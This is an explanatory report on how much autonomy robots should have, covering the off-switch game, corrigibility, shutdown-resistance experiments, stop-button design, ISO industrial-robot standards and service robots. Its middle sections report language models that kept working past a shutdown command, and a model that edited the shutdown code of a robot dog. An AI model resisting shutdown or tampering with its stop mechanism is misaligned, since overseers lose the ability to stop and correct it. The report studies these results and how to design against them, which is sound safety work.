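Asking is better by 6 points, all from avoiding the isolation ward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, a robot never does better by bypassing a rational person, and does strictly worse if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. This resembles the familiar result in decision theory that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

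Real people misjudge some cases. If the person is right with probability *q*, whether the short cut is good or bad, the value of asking becomes

0.7 × *q* × 10 − 0.3 × (1 − *q*) × 20 = 13*q* − 6

This is at least 1, the value of going ahead, only if *q* is at least 7/13, or about 54 per cent. So a robot that is fairly unsure of itself should defer even to a person whose judgement is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. The threshold rises steeply with the robot's confidence.

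| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a perfect judge | How often the judge must be right for asking to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 54% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 90% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 98% |

The robot's confidence may be unjustified. Suppose it is 99 per cent confident about short cuts like this one, but 30 per cent of them are actually bad. It would calculate that it should ignore a person who is right 90 per cent of the time. But asking that person would actually earn 5.7 points on average, while going ahead without asking would earn only 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct.

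They also accept that a robot should sometimes bypass a person. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not give the toddler an off switch, because the goal is clear and the toddler is a very poor judge. Milli and colleagues make a similar point about a child who accidentally switches a car to manual driving. But neither case requires the car to weigh anyone's judgement on the road. A designer can decide in advance that small children have no authority over the car, just as the hospital's badge reader controls who may open a drawer.

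The paper's more general formula covers a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to defer = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, and π′ is its slope, which is large when the person's decision depends sharply on whether the action is good or bad. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the person's discernment. The second is the robot's expected loss if the person overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of belief and human error, on the grounds that the normal distribution and the original model of mistakes are usually unrealistic.

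A designer cannot simply make the robot very uncertain, because it would then be bad at choosing which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulation that extra uncertainty made the robot less valuable to its user, and that the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. This gives the minimal-autonomy principle some support, because a robot with few options loses less value when its designers make it readily defer to people.

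Two simplifications limit how far the game applies to a working robot. First, the robot loses nothing by asking. If the delivery robot loses 3 points by waiting for an answer, the person in the first example must be right 77 per cent of the time, not 54, and the robot faces the problem that Scerri and colleagues studied in their office assistants. Second, the robot can learn about the action's value only from the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might have reason to disable its switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

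### Corrigibility

In the off-switch game, a robot accepts being switched off because the person probably knows better, so it has less reason to accept once it is sure of its own judgment. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had already proposed a stronger requirement, that an AI system cooperate with what its creators regard as a correction, even though its goals would by default give it a reason to resist. They call such a system corrigible. It should at least tolerate attempts to change it or turn it off, and not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should also tend to repair broken safety measures, or report them, and preserve its programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds new systems.

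Soares and colleagues doubted that uncertainty about goals would achieve this. They imagined a system designed to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by expressing displeasure. The system might study which drugs satisfy people most, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them, because it is uncertain only about what satisfies people and not about whether satisfaction is the goal. Milli and colleagues later found the same problem in simulations, where a robot with the wrong list of possible preferences overrode good orders.

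They were also sceptical of adding penalties for deception or for blocking the off switch. A capable system would still have a reason to look for ways to influence its programmers that the penalties did not cover, and they thought it unwise to build a system that runs such a search, even if they expected the search to fail.

To make the problem manageable, they concentrated on a single shutdown button and looked for a scoring rule that would meet five conditions:

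1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal job as well as it can.

The second and third conditions can conflict. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for finishing a job and *c* points for shutting down on command, and there is an even chance that someone will press the button. If the robot does nothing, it can expect 5 + *c*/2 points. If it can block the button by losing 1 point, it ends up with 9, which is better whenever *c* is below 8. If it can instead provoke someone into pressing the button, also by losing 1 point, it ends up with *c* − 1, which is better whenever *c* is above 12. A robot with too large a reward for shutting down might do something alarming just to make people stop it.

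Setting *c* at exactly 10 removes both incentives, since the robot gets the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. However, this also gives the robot no incentive to keep the button working, so it would fall short of the full definition of corrigibility. Soares and colleagues knew of no rule that met all five conditions.

They also pointed out that simple machines don't raise these problems, because they are easy to program to stop when someone presses a button. The problems begin when a system can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking access to the button or talking people out of pressing it. Unlike the medicine cabinet, a robot that plans with a large language model might be able to consider these options.

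Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes how much the theory establishes. Staying switched on helps an agent achieve almost any single goal, but an agent may have several goals, possibly including respect for what people want. Whether it would resist being switched off then depends on how it weighs them, which the usual argument doesn't specify. Thorstad is mainly concerned with whether AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity, and thinks the evidence for that needs to be much stronger. But the point about mixed goals applies equally to a robot in a corridor, which is a reason to look at how current models behave.

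### Do language models let themselves be stopped?

The largest test that Thorstad discusses comes from Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. They gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and a command to fetch each one. Partway through, they told the models that using the command again would run a script to shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered further problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

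When a user message included an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent of runs for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction, it still resisted in 2 per cent of runs. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to stop AI agents, notes that most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt. This is surprising because developers use the system prompt to set a model's standing instructions, which are supposed to carry more weight than a user's message.

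Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* suggests a more mundane explanation, that the instructions were ambiguous. A team at the company recreated the test with a stricter standard, counting a model as compliant only if it immediately ran the command that would shut it down. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. When the team told it in advance to accept a shutdown, it complied in 84 per cent. When the team made clear that accepting a shutdown took priority over the maths, and that the model should keep running the command, it complied every time.

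The team then told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced with a newer model, which should have brought out any drive to survive. Gemini still complied in all 1,000 runs. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in over 500 runs. All three models complied every time when the shutdown request came after they had finished the maths. Gemini's written reasoning had often included speculation that getting past the shutdown might be the real puzzle. The team concluded that the models were mostly trying to finish their assigned task, and that the test was too confusing to provide much evidence about self-preservation.

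One commenter on the post objected that the models had followed exactly the reasoning that worries people, because they resisted being switched off once they worked out that it would stop them from finishing a task. Clear instructions outweighed that reasoning in this case, the commenter argued, but nobody can write an instruction for every case. Another commenter answered that resisting a shutdown because it interrupts a particular task is much narrower than a general tendency to preserve oneself, and that the narrower tendency was enough to explain the results.

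Thorstad largely sides with the sceptics, because the experiment used a single, harmless task and most of the resistance that survived a clear instruction came from one model. The last point is fair, but a robot's operators will not always think to give that instruction, and without it three of the most capable models resisted nearly every time. The psychologist Peter J. Marshall, in an article summarised by the Romanian news site Digi24 in *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*, leaves open why some resistance persisted. He compares the models with a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery is low, which nobody takes for a will to live because its designers built in the behaviour.

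For someone who needs to stop a machine, how often it ignores the command matters more than why. Even after 1,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, or one ignored command in 330, at 95 per cent confidence. That might be tolerable for a request to pause, but is far too high for an emergency stop. The models tested also date from 2025, and later ones may do better or worse.

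### A robot dog with a red button

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a similar test that Palisade Research later ran on a physical robot. A language model controlled a robot dog to patrol a room, using the dog's camera and issuing movement commands. Pressing a big red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at its next action. When the model detected someone pressing the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for instance by changing the code responsible for it.

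This happened in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Ten trials are too few to tell whether the two rates really differ, since 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it in simulation.

The demonstration shows that the behaviour can occur outside a purely virtual task. The stop button was also badly designed, because it depended on code that the model could edit. *The Law of Stop* makes the general point that a model's output takes effect only when the surrounding program executes it. If the program had not allowed the model to change the shutdown code, the dog would still have stopped, whatever the model wrote. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege would have ruled out that access, because patrolling a room does not require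 it.

Robots are easier to stop than other AI systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no single button can turn off a powerful AI system, because it runs across many computers. A robot's model may also run in a distant data centre, but its motors are all in one body. Cutting their power stops the robot from driving into anyone, even if the model is still running.

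### Why a stop differs from other orders

The argument for letting a robot override people depends on how much harm a wrong decision does each way. Let *r* be the probability that a person has good reason to stop the robot, *L* the harm if the robot ignores a justified stop, and *D* the cost of stopping for nothing. The robot should obey if

*r* × *L* > (1 − *r*) × *D*

If an injury counts as 1,000 times worse than a needless stop, a robot should obey an order to stop whenever the chance that the person is right exceeds about 1 in 1,000. Even someone with very poor judgment will usually be right more often than that. An order to take a longer route is different, because wrongly obeying it may be about as bad as wrongly refusing it.

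In practice, engineers don't leave the calculation to the robot. Under the European Union's machinery regulation (Annex III, section 1.2.4.3), an emergency stop must be available and working at all times, whatever mode the machine is in, so a machine may not suspend it while operating autonomously, whatever its software calculates. The stop is a safety function, a part of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury, and engineers certify it to a stated reliability. The regulation accepts software as a safety component, so the stop need not be purely mechanical, but a stop that a language model could rewrite would be hard to certify.

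The drawback is that people will sometimes press the button for no good reason. If a visitor stops the delivery robot out of curiosity, some medicines are delayed and someone has to restart it. These problems are minor, but a needless stop is more serious when stopping is itself dangerous.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A wheeled cabinet without power stands still. A two-legged robot without power falls over, because it stays upright only by constantly adjusting its balance. A rigid rod 1.7 metres tall that topples from upright lands with its top moving at

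√(3*gh*) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7 metres per second

which is a fast sprint for most people. A real robot bends as it falls, so this is only a rough guide, but nobody would want to be standing next to one. Pressing the button to protect a patient could bring the robot down on top of them.

The European rule covers the problem in general terms. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements where necessary. A humanoid could, for example, kneel or sit before its motors lose power. But the robot then needs working sensors and balance control to stop, even though the person who pressed the button no longer trusts it. The robot that froze with its drill in the wall at the DARPA Robotics Challenge also relied on its balance control.

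Designers could limit the problem by separating the balance controller from the software that plans the robot's work. The stop button would disconnect the planner at once, and the much simpler controller would lower the robot to the ground. If the robot was not down within a few seconds, a timer would cut the power anyway. This would deal with a misbehaving planner, including a language model that would otherwise keep working. It would not help much if the balance controller had failed, because the robot would then fall regardless of how the stop was designed.

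No international safety standard yet deals specifically with industrial robots of this kind. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) approved work on one, ISO 25785-1, in May 2025. ZDNet Korea reported in early 2026 that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on the standard and aimed to publish it around May 2028. The report was based on a talk by Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, an American automation trade association.

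According to Franklin, the industry struggled to define a humanoid because designs have different numbers of arms and legs, and some have wheels. The group therefore based the standard's scope on whether a robot can stay upright without power. The standard will cover industrial mobile robots that need continuous control to stay upright, including four-legged and balancing wheeled machines as well as two-legged ones. ISO already has separate safety standards for industrial and service robots, and humanoids are on the boundary between the two categories.

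Standards are voluntary, but Franklin expects customers and regulators to make this one hard to avoid. He advises manufacturers to plan for it from the start of design. Until the standard is published, a hospital considering a two-legged robot will have to ask the manufacturer what the stop button does when the robot is halfway through a step or leaning over a bed.

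## How are industrial robots kept to their task?

Engineers have decades of experience with arms bolted to a factory floor, though they are still writing the safety rules for robots that balance. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the second part of ISO 10218, defines an industrial robot as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". The same arm can weld car doors, stack boxes or spread glue. It does only one of these because an integrator, the company that builds the arm into a working machine, gives it one tool, one program and one place to work. Factories therefore keep the arm's broad abilities but restrict its authority by limiting its task, its space and the conditions under which it may move.

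### A fixed program behind a fence

In the simplest arrangement, a welding arm repeats a stored sequence of movements inside a fence. It has very little autonomy. If a car door arrives 5 centimetres out of place, the arm welds in the wrong spot unless the integrator has added a sensor to check the door's position.

Engineers limit an industrial robot arm's space in stages. Its maximum space is everywhere the arm, its tool and the part it holds could reach. Mechanical stops or safety software reduce this to a restricted space, and the program normally uses only part of that, called the operating space. An arm that reaches 2 metres and can turn full circle covers about 12.6 square metres of floor, but stops that limit it to a quarter turn reduce this to about 3.1. A programming mistake could still send the arm to the wrong place, but only within those 3.1 square metres.

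The main condition is that nobody is inside the fence. Opening the gate stops the arm, which stays stopped until someone closes the gate and resets the system. Where people or parts often need to pass, a light curtain can replace the gate. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes this as the usual industrial arrangement, in which the robot stops as soon as anything crosses the beams. ISO 10218 also assumes that the workplace keeps out the public and that everyone near the robot is a working adult, and it does not apply to a delivery robot in a hospital corridor.

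The standard also ties the safety assessment to the task. It covers a "robot application", which includes the program and the parts the arm handles. ISO points out that a small load, such as a hot metal bolt, can be harmful, while a large one, such as a box of paper tissues, can be harmless. An integrator who replaces the tissues with hot bolts has new risks to assess, even if the arm makes the same movements.

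A fenced arm follows the minimal-autonomy principle closely, since it does not have to detect people or predict where they will walk. But the fence keeps people away, so it suits only jobs that can be done without them.

### Four ways to work near people

Some jobs need both a person and a robot. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* gives the example of fitting collars onto the fasteners of an aircraft fuselage, where some fasteners are much harder to reach than others. It compares three designs for this job: a robot behind a fence, a robot kept apart from the workers by fixed sensors, and an autonomous robot with a safety zone that changes as it works. Each successive design gives the robot more freedom but requires the safety system to measure more.

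In 2016, ISO published a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, that set out four methods for letting people and robots share a space:

- **Monitored stop.** The robot stands still, with its motors powered, while a person is in the shared area. A safety function cuts the power if it moves.
- **Hand guiding.** A person moves the arm directly, using a control device on or near its tool.
- **Speed and separation monitoring.** Sensors track how close people are, and the robot slows down or stops before anyone can reach it.
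- **Power and force limiting.** The robot may touch people, but not hard enough to exceed set limits on force and pressure.

None of these requires the robot to make complicated decisions. In hand guiding, the person makes nearly all of them. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot or a separate system must measure distances, but the response is always to slow down or stop. An executive at Veo Robotics, which sold such systems, explained in Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety* that this is because a moving robot is considered hazardous and a stationary one safe. This is reasonable for an arm bolted to the floor, but not for a robot that falls over when it loses power.

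The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated most of ISO/TS 15066 and rearranged it. Hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting now appear together under collaborative applications. Monitored stop is now called "monitored standstill" and is one of the safety functions that an integrator can use in any application.

ISO also dropped the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only a complete application can be collaborative. A light, slow arm may be safe to work beside when it holds a foam pad but not when it holds a knife. Safety therefore depends on the robot's job and surroundings, as does how much autonomy it should have.

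Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new editions clause by clause in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. They found that the move made the old specification's formula for the distance between people and robots binding. The limits on force and pressure, which cover 29 regions of the body, remain guidance, but the main text requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures.

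Roberta Nelson Shea led the group that introduced the specification and now works for the robot manufacturer Universal Robots. In *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025), she says she expects it to become separate again, as a standard of its own.

ISO 10218 is voluntary, but following it can help show that a machine is legal. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition, explains that once the European Union lists the standard in its Official Journal, a machine that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies must withdraw any conflicting national standards by March 2027.

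### How far away must a person be?

In speed and separation monitoring, the robot must be able to stop before a person reaches it. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

protective distance = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person walks before the robot has stopped. S_r is how far the robot moves before it begins to brake, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C allows for the distance a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

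If nobody measures the person's speed, the formula assumes 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk straight towards the robot. With a reaction time T_r, a stopping time T_s and a robot speed v_r, the first two terms are

S_h = 1.6 × (T_r + T_s)

S_r = v_r × T_r

Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, and travels 0.15 metres while braking. With 0.2 metres for the three margins together, the protective distance is

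1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 metres

At 2 metres per second, the same braking force takes twice as long to stop the arm, and the arm travels four times as far while braking. The stopping time is then 0.6 seconds and the braking travel 0.6 metres:

1.6 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 2.12 metres

The table adds a slower arm with the same brakes. All distances are in metres.

| Robot speed | Person's walk | Robot before braking | Robot while braking | Margins | Protective distance |
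|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 1 m/s | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1.09 |
| 2 m/s | 1.12 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.12 |

The person's walk makes up more than half of the distance in every row. Better brakes shorten that walk as well as the robot's own travel, because the arm stops sooner. Slowing the robot also slows its work, so an integrator can have the arm work at 2 metres per second while the area is clear and slow to 0.5 when someone comes near. The person can then come as close as 0.69 metres before the arm has to stop.

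The safety distance varies a good deal between robots. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates about 0.8 metres for the UR3, a small arm that takes 0.4 seconds to stop, when it moves at half its nominal speed. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives 0.236 metres, before most of the margins are added, for a robot that reacts in 0.004 seconds and stops in 0.1 seconds.

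The second figure is probably too low. It combines a speed of 5 metres per second with 5 centimetres of braking travel, but a robot that brakes steadily from that speed in a tenth of a second travels 25 centimetres. Correcting this raises the distance to about 0.44 metres. The published figure might be right for a much slower movement, so an integrator should take the speed, stopping time and braking travel from the same test.

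### When contact is allowed

Power and force limiting allows a person to come closer still, because it permits contact with the robot. ISO distinguishes two kinds of contact. In a transient contact, the robot bumps into someone who can move away. In a quasi-static contact, it pins part of the body against something, such as a hand against a table. The force limit is generally lower for pinning because the force can last.

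For a bump, a simple model treats the body as a spring that absorbs the energy of the collision:

highest safe speed = F / √(μk)

F is the force limit and k is the stiffness of the body part. μ combines the person's mass (m_h) and the robot's effective mass (m_r), with 1/μ = 1/m_h + 1/m_r. In the model, the robot's effective mass includes the load and half the mass of the arm's moving parts.

Suppose an arm bumps someone in the chest, where the force limit is 280 newtons and the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre, and the person's mass is taken as 40 kilograms. A light arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 5-kilogram load has an effective mass of 15 kilograms, so the reduced mass μ is about 10.9 kilograms and the highest safe speed is about 0.54 metres per second. For a heavy arm with 200 kilograms of moving parts and a 20-kilogram load, the highest safe speed is about 0.32 metres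 per second. Pressure limits or a chance of hitting the head could reduce either speed further.

The light arm cannot move much faster than half a metre per second while it might hit someone, and the heavy arm must move even more slowly. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that integrators typically set one constant speed based on the worst possible collision at a workplace, which lengthens every cycle of the job. Hartmann and colleagues therefore expect faster jobs will often do better with speed and separation monitoring or a physical barrier.

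### Why safety functions are separate from planning

The distances and speeds protect people only if something reliably enforces them. In an industrial robot, safety functions do this, and engineers keep them separate from the software that plans the work. If the planner commanded an arm to move at 1.5 metres per second near a person, a safety function with its own measurement of the arm's speed would detect this and cut power to the motors, even if the planner had failed to detect the person.

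The main reason for the separation is the reliability that the standards require. For most industrial robots, ISO 10218 requires safety functions to meet performance level d or an equivalent, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. To show this by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about 3 million hours without a failure. A hundred robots running day and night would take nearly three and a half years.

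Engineers mostly establish reliability through design. They use components with known failure rates, duplicate the important ones and have the circuits check each other, then calculate how often a dangerous failure would still occur. This is practical for a function that compares a measured speed with a limit, but much harder for planning software, which may have millions of lines of code and change whenever the factory changes its product.

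Keeping the planner separate from the speed limit lets a factory update the planner without proving again that the speed limit is reliable. The integrator still has to reassess the application, because a new program may bring new hazards, such as a hot bolt held at head height.

The 2025 edition requires much more of this protection than the 2011 one. Nelson Shea, who works for a robot manufacturer, reports that the part for manufacturers used to require only a few safety functions and now requires more than 20, and that every manufacturer has gaps to fill. She presents most of the new requirements, though, as ones that careful readers could already infer from the old edition.

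Hartmann and colleagues report that the safety settings must now also have a checksum, a number calculated from all the settings. If someone changes a speed limit from 250 to 2,500 millimetres per second, the checksum changes too, so an inspector can tell that the settings are not the ones the integrator tested. Manufacturers and integrators must also assess whether an attacker could get into the robot's controls.

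The requirements are now lighter for the least dangerous robots. A Class I robot has moving parts of no more than 10 kilograms, exerts no more than 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second. Its safety functions need only meet performance level b, which allows up to one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years of continuous running. Hartmann and colleagues expect this to make small robots cheaper. The standard thus requires more assurance for robots that could do more harm, but it judges that harm by mass, force and speed, not by autonomy.

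Separation has limits. A safety function can check that an arm stays within its permitted space and speed, but it usually cannot detect whether the arm is gluing the right part. Some safety functions also need a detailed picture of the surroundings. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) describes speed and separation monitoring as the work of "external, intelligent observer systems", which are considerably more complicated than a switch on a gate.

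Himmelsbach and colleagues propose a safety system that distinguishes people from driverless carts and lets carts come closer to the robot arm, since hitting a cart only costs money. Existing sensors treat both alike, so the arm slows down or stops whenever a cart delivers parts. They considered a pressure-sensitive floor, but it could confuse the two, because a heavy worker carrying a load can put up to 60 kilograms on one foot, while one wheel of a light cart may carry only 50. They chose thermal cameras, which detected a person up to 4 metres away.

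Distinguishing people from objects makes errors matter much more. A sensor that treats everything as a person can only stop the robot needlessly, but one that mistakes a person for a cart could let the arm hit them. Himmelsbach and colleagues acknowledge that clothing, helmets and masks weaken the heat signal. Their experiment was a proof of concept, and a factory would need far stronger evidence before using such a system to shorten the protective distance. The problem is greater still when the system learns to recognise people from data, which is one reason European law has special rules for safety components that learn.

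### Vehicles on fixed routes and vehicles that choose their own

Vehicles that carry parts around a factory are not fenced in. An automated guided vehicle follows a fixed route, often marked by a wire or magnetic tape in the floor, and waits if something blocks it. An autonomous mobile robot, such as the hospital's delivery robot, plans its own route and can go around obstacles.

ISO 3691-4, the standard for what ISO calls driverless industrial trucks, covers both. ISO published it in 2020 and revised it in 2023. It requires vehicles to detect people in their path and divides the floor into zones according to who can enter and how much room they have to get out of the way. Making a vehicle safe therefore includes preparing the floor, and a vehicle that is allowed to go anywhere requires more preparation.

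Suppose a guided vehicle follows a 200-metre loop and needs a strip 2 metres wide. Someone has to check 400 square metres for narrow gaps, blind corners and overhanging shelves. If a mobile robot may use the whole of a 5,000-square-metre hall, there is 12.5 times as much floor to check. Part of the hall must also be checked again whenever someone rearranges the shelves, whereas the guided vehicle's strip changes only when someone moves the line.

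The number of routes grows much faster than the area. If the aisles form a grid of five blocks by five, there are 252 equally short routes from one corner to the opposite one. The robot detects people and brakes the same way on every route, so instead of testing each one, the integrator has to show that the robot can stop in time wherever it might be.

The stopping distance an integrator must allow for depends on the most slippery part of the floor the vehicle can reach. A vehicle that travels at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in a tenth of a second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared stops within about 1.3 metres. On an oily patch where it can brake only half as hard, it needs 2.4 metres. If the vehicle is guided along a fixed line, the integrator can check that line for oily patches. If it roams freely, the integrator has to check the whole hall, assume the longer distance everywhere,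 or keep the robot out of areas where oil is likely.

Limiting the robot's authority can avoid much of the checking that autonomy requires. A factory might approve three corridors and let the robot choose among them. The robot could still go around a stray pallet, and most of the hall would need no checking.

ISO defines an arm on a mobile base as an industrial robot but excludes the hazards of driving it around. An integrator has to apply ISO 10218 to the arm and something like ISO 3691-4 to the base, then consider hazards that neither standard fully covers, such as the arm sticking out beyond the area the base's sensors protect.

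### Accidents

In "Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017", Larry Layne (2023) of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health identified 41 deaths. Most involved stationary robots, and in most cases the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power. Many of these workers were doing maintenance.

Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in "Robot-related injuries in the workplace", studied 77 accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe injury reports that American employers must file. Stationary robots accounted for 54 and mobile robots for 23. The stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso, while the mobile robots mainly broke people's legs and feet.

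These counts do not show that mobile robots are safer, because factories have used far more stationary ones and neither study gives a rate per robot or per hour of work. The studies cannot show whether a robot that chooses its own route injures more people than one on a fixed line. The studies probably miss some accidents, since Layne searched the records for keywords and the injury reports cover only severe cases.

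The deaths during maintenance are more informative because they count against the idea that a robot is safe if it has very little autonomy. A fence protects people only while they stay outside it, and a technician has to go in, sometimes with the power on. A fixed program offers little protection inside the fence, because the technician may not know which step the robot will carry out next or that it is waiting for a signal to start.

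The 2025 edition addresses some of this. Integrators must consider 22 kinds of task in their risk assessment, from installation to disposal, up from 10 in 2011. The standard also sets requirements for holding the arm in position, releasing stored energy and preventing people from becoming trapped inside the protected area. It is too early for accident figures to show whether these changes help.

### One machine for each job, or one humanoid?

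More flexible robots usually cost more. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* reports that arms designed to work beside people cost 50 to over 100 per cent more than ordinary industrial arms, and are slower and less precise. It recommends keeping the ordinary arm and adding sensors around it. These prices date from about 2021 and have probably changed. Most buyers around that time also chose traditional industrial robots, which made up more than 95 per cent of those installed worldwide from 2017 to 2019, according to *Flexible sensor concept and an integrated collision sensing for efficient human-robot collaboration*.

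A humanoid is a much larger step towards flexibility. Whether it is worth buying depends on how busy each job would keep a specialised machine. In an invented example, an arm with its fence and tools costs €20,000 a year, while a humanoid costs €30,000 a year and works half as fast. Either can run for 4,000 hours a year.

If one welding job would keep an arm busy all year, the factory would need two humanoids to replace it, at a cost of €60,000 instead of €20,000. But if the factory has five small jobs in different places, each of which would take an arm 400 hours, it would need five arms, at €100,000 a year. One humanoid could do all five jobs in 4,000 hours for €30,000.

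The second comparison leaves out the cost of assessing the humanoid for each job. Under ISO 10218, each combination of tool, parts and program is an application that someone has to assess, so a machine that does five jobs needs five assessments. If each assessment added €14,000 a year, the humanoid would cost as much as the five arms. The added cost could be substantial, because Hartmann and colleagues expect the new measurements and documents to raise engineering costs even for simple applications in which people and robots share a space.

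Instead of five arms, the factory could put one arm on a wheeled base and move it from job to job. The arm would still need five assessments, but it would not have to balance, and on a flat floor it could do each job without legs.

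## How much autonomy do service robots have in practice?

Service robots do jobs for people in places such as homes, hospitals and streets, where they have to cope with children, visitors and furniture that gets moved. A factory, by contrast, can keep the public out and train everyone who works near its robots. Beer, Fisk and Rogers, in *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, place service robots on a continuum from teleoperated to fully autonomous. They think designers should ask what a robot should do, and to what extent, before asking what it can do.

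Companies have given service robots the most independence where the job is narrow and mistakes have minor consequences. The table compares four kinds of service robot as of late 2026.

| Robot | Decides alone | Needs a person for | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner | Its path, and when to recharge | Clearing the floor, freeing it when stuck | Almost any other job |
| Surgical robot | Usually nothing; a few carry out an approved plan | Nearly every movement, or approval of the plan | Decide on treatment |
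| Delivery robot | Its route, and how to avoid obstacles | Loading, unloading and unusual blockages | Climb stairs, in most designs |
| Home humanoid | Balance, simple errands, some floor cleaning | Most complicated or unfamiliar chores | Finish varied chores reliably |

### Vacuum cleaners

A robot vacuum cleans on a schedule, chooses its own path and returns to its charger without supervision. According to *Towards Natural Language Environment* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), early cleaning robots had only elementary navigation, but better sensors, mapping and machine learning now let them find their way around complex homes. The robots have become much more autonomous, but nearly all of this ability still goes into cleaning the floor.

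Owners can tolerate a robot vacuum's wrong decisions because a small, slow machine close to the floor does little damage. A mistake usually leaves a dirty patch or a robot stuck under the sofa. Owners also do part of the work in advance by picking up the socks and cables that would otherwise stop it.

In 2025, the Chinese company Roborock began selling a robot vacuum with a folding arm that moves socks and other light objects out of the way. The arm helps with the primary task, since the robot cannot clean under a sock. But it also lets the robot move the owner's belongings, so someone has to test which objects it picks up and where it puts them.

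### Surgical robots

Most surgical robots have very little autonomy. A surgeon using da Vinci, the best-known one, sits at a console and moves a pair of controls, and the robot's instruments copy the movements on a smaller scale inside the patient. The robot steadies the movements, but the surgeon decides where to cut.

Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels of autonomy for such machines:

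- Level 0, no autonomy: the robot follows the surgeon's movements.
- Level 1, robot assistance: the surgeon stays in continuous control, but the robot guides the movement, for instance by keeping a tool inside a boundary.
- Level 2, task autonomy: the surgeon starts a specific task, such as a row of stitches, and the robot carries it out.
- Level 3, conditional autonomy: the robot proposes ways to do a task, and the surgeon selects or approves one.
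- Level 4, high autonomy: the robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision.
- Level 5, full autonomy: the robot performs an entire operation without a person.

Levels 1 to 3 differ mostly in how much work the surgeon hands over to the robot. Level 4 is a bigger step because it gives the robot authority over the patient's treatment. Yang and colleagues pointed out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices but not the practice of medicine, and a robot at the highest levels would arguably be a device that practices medicine.

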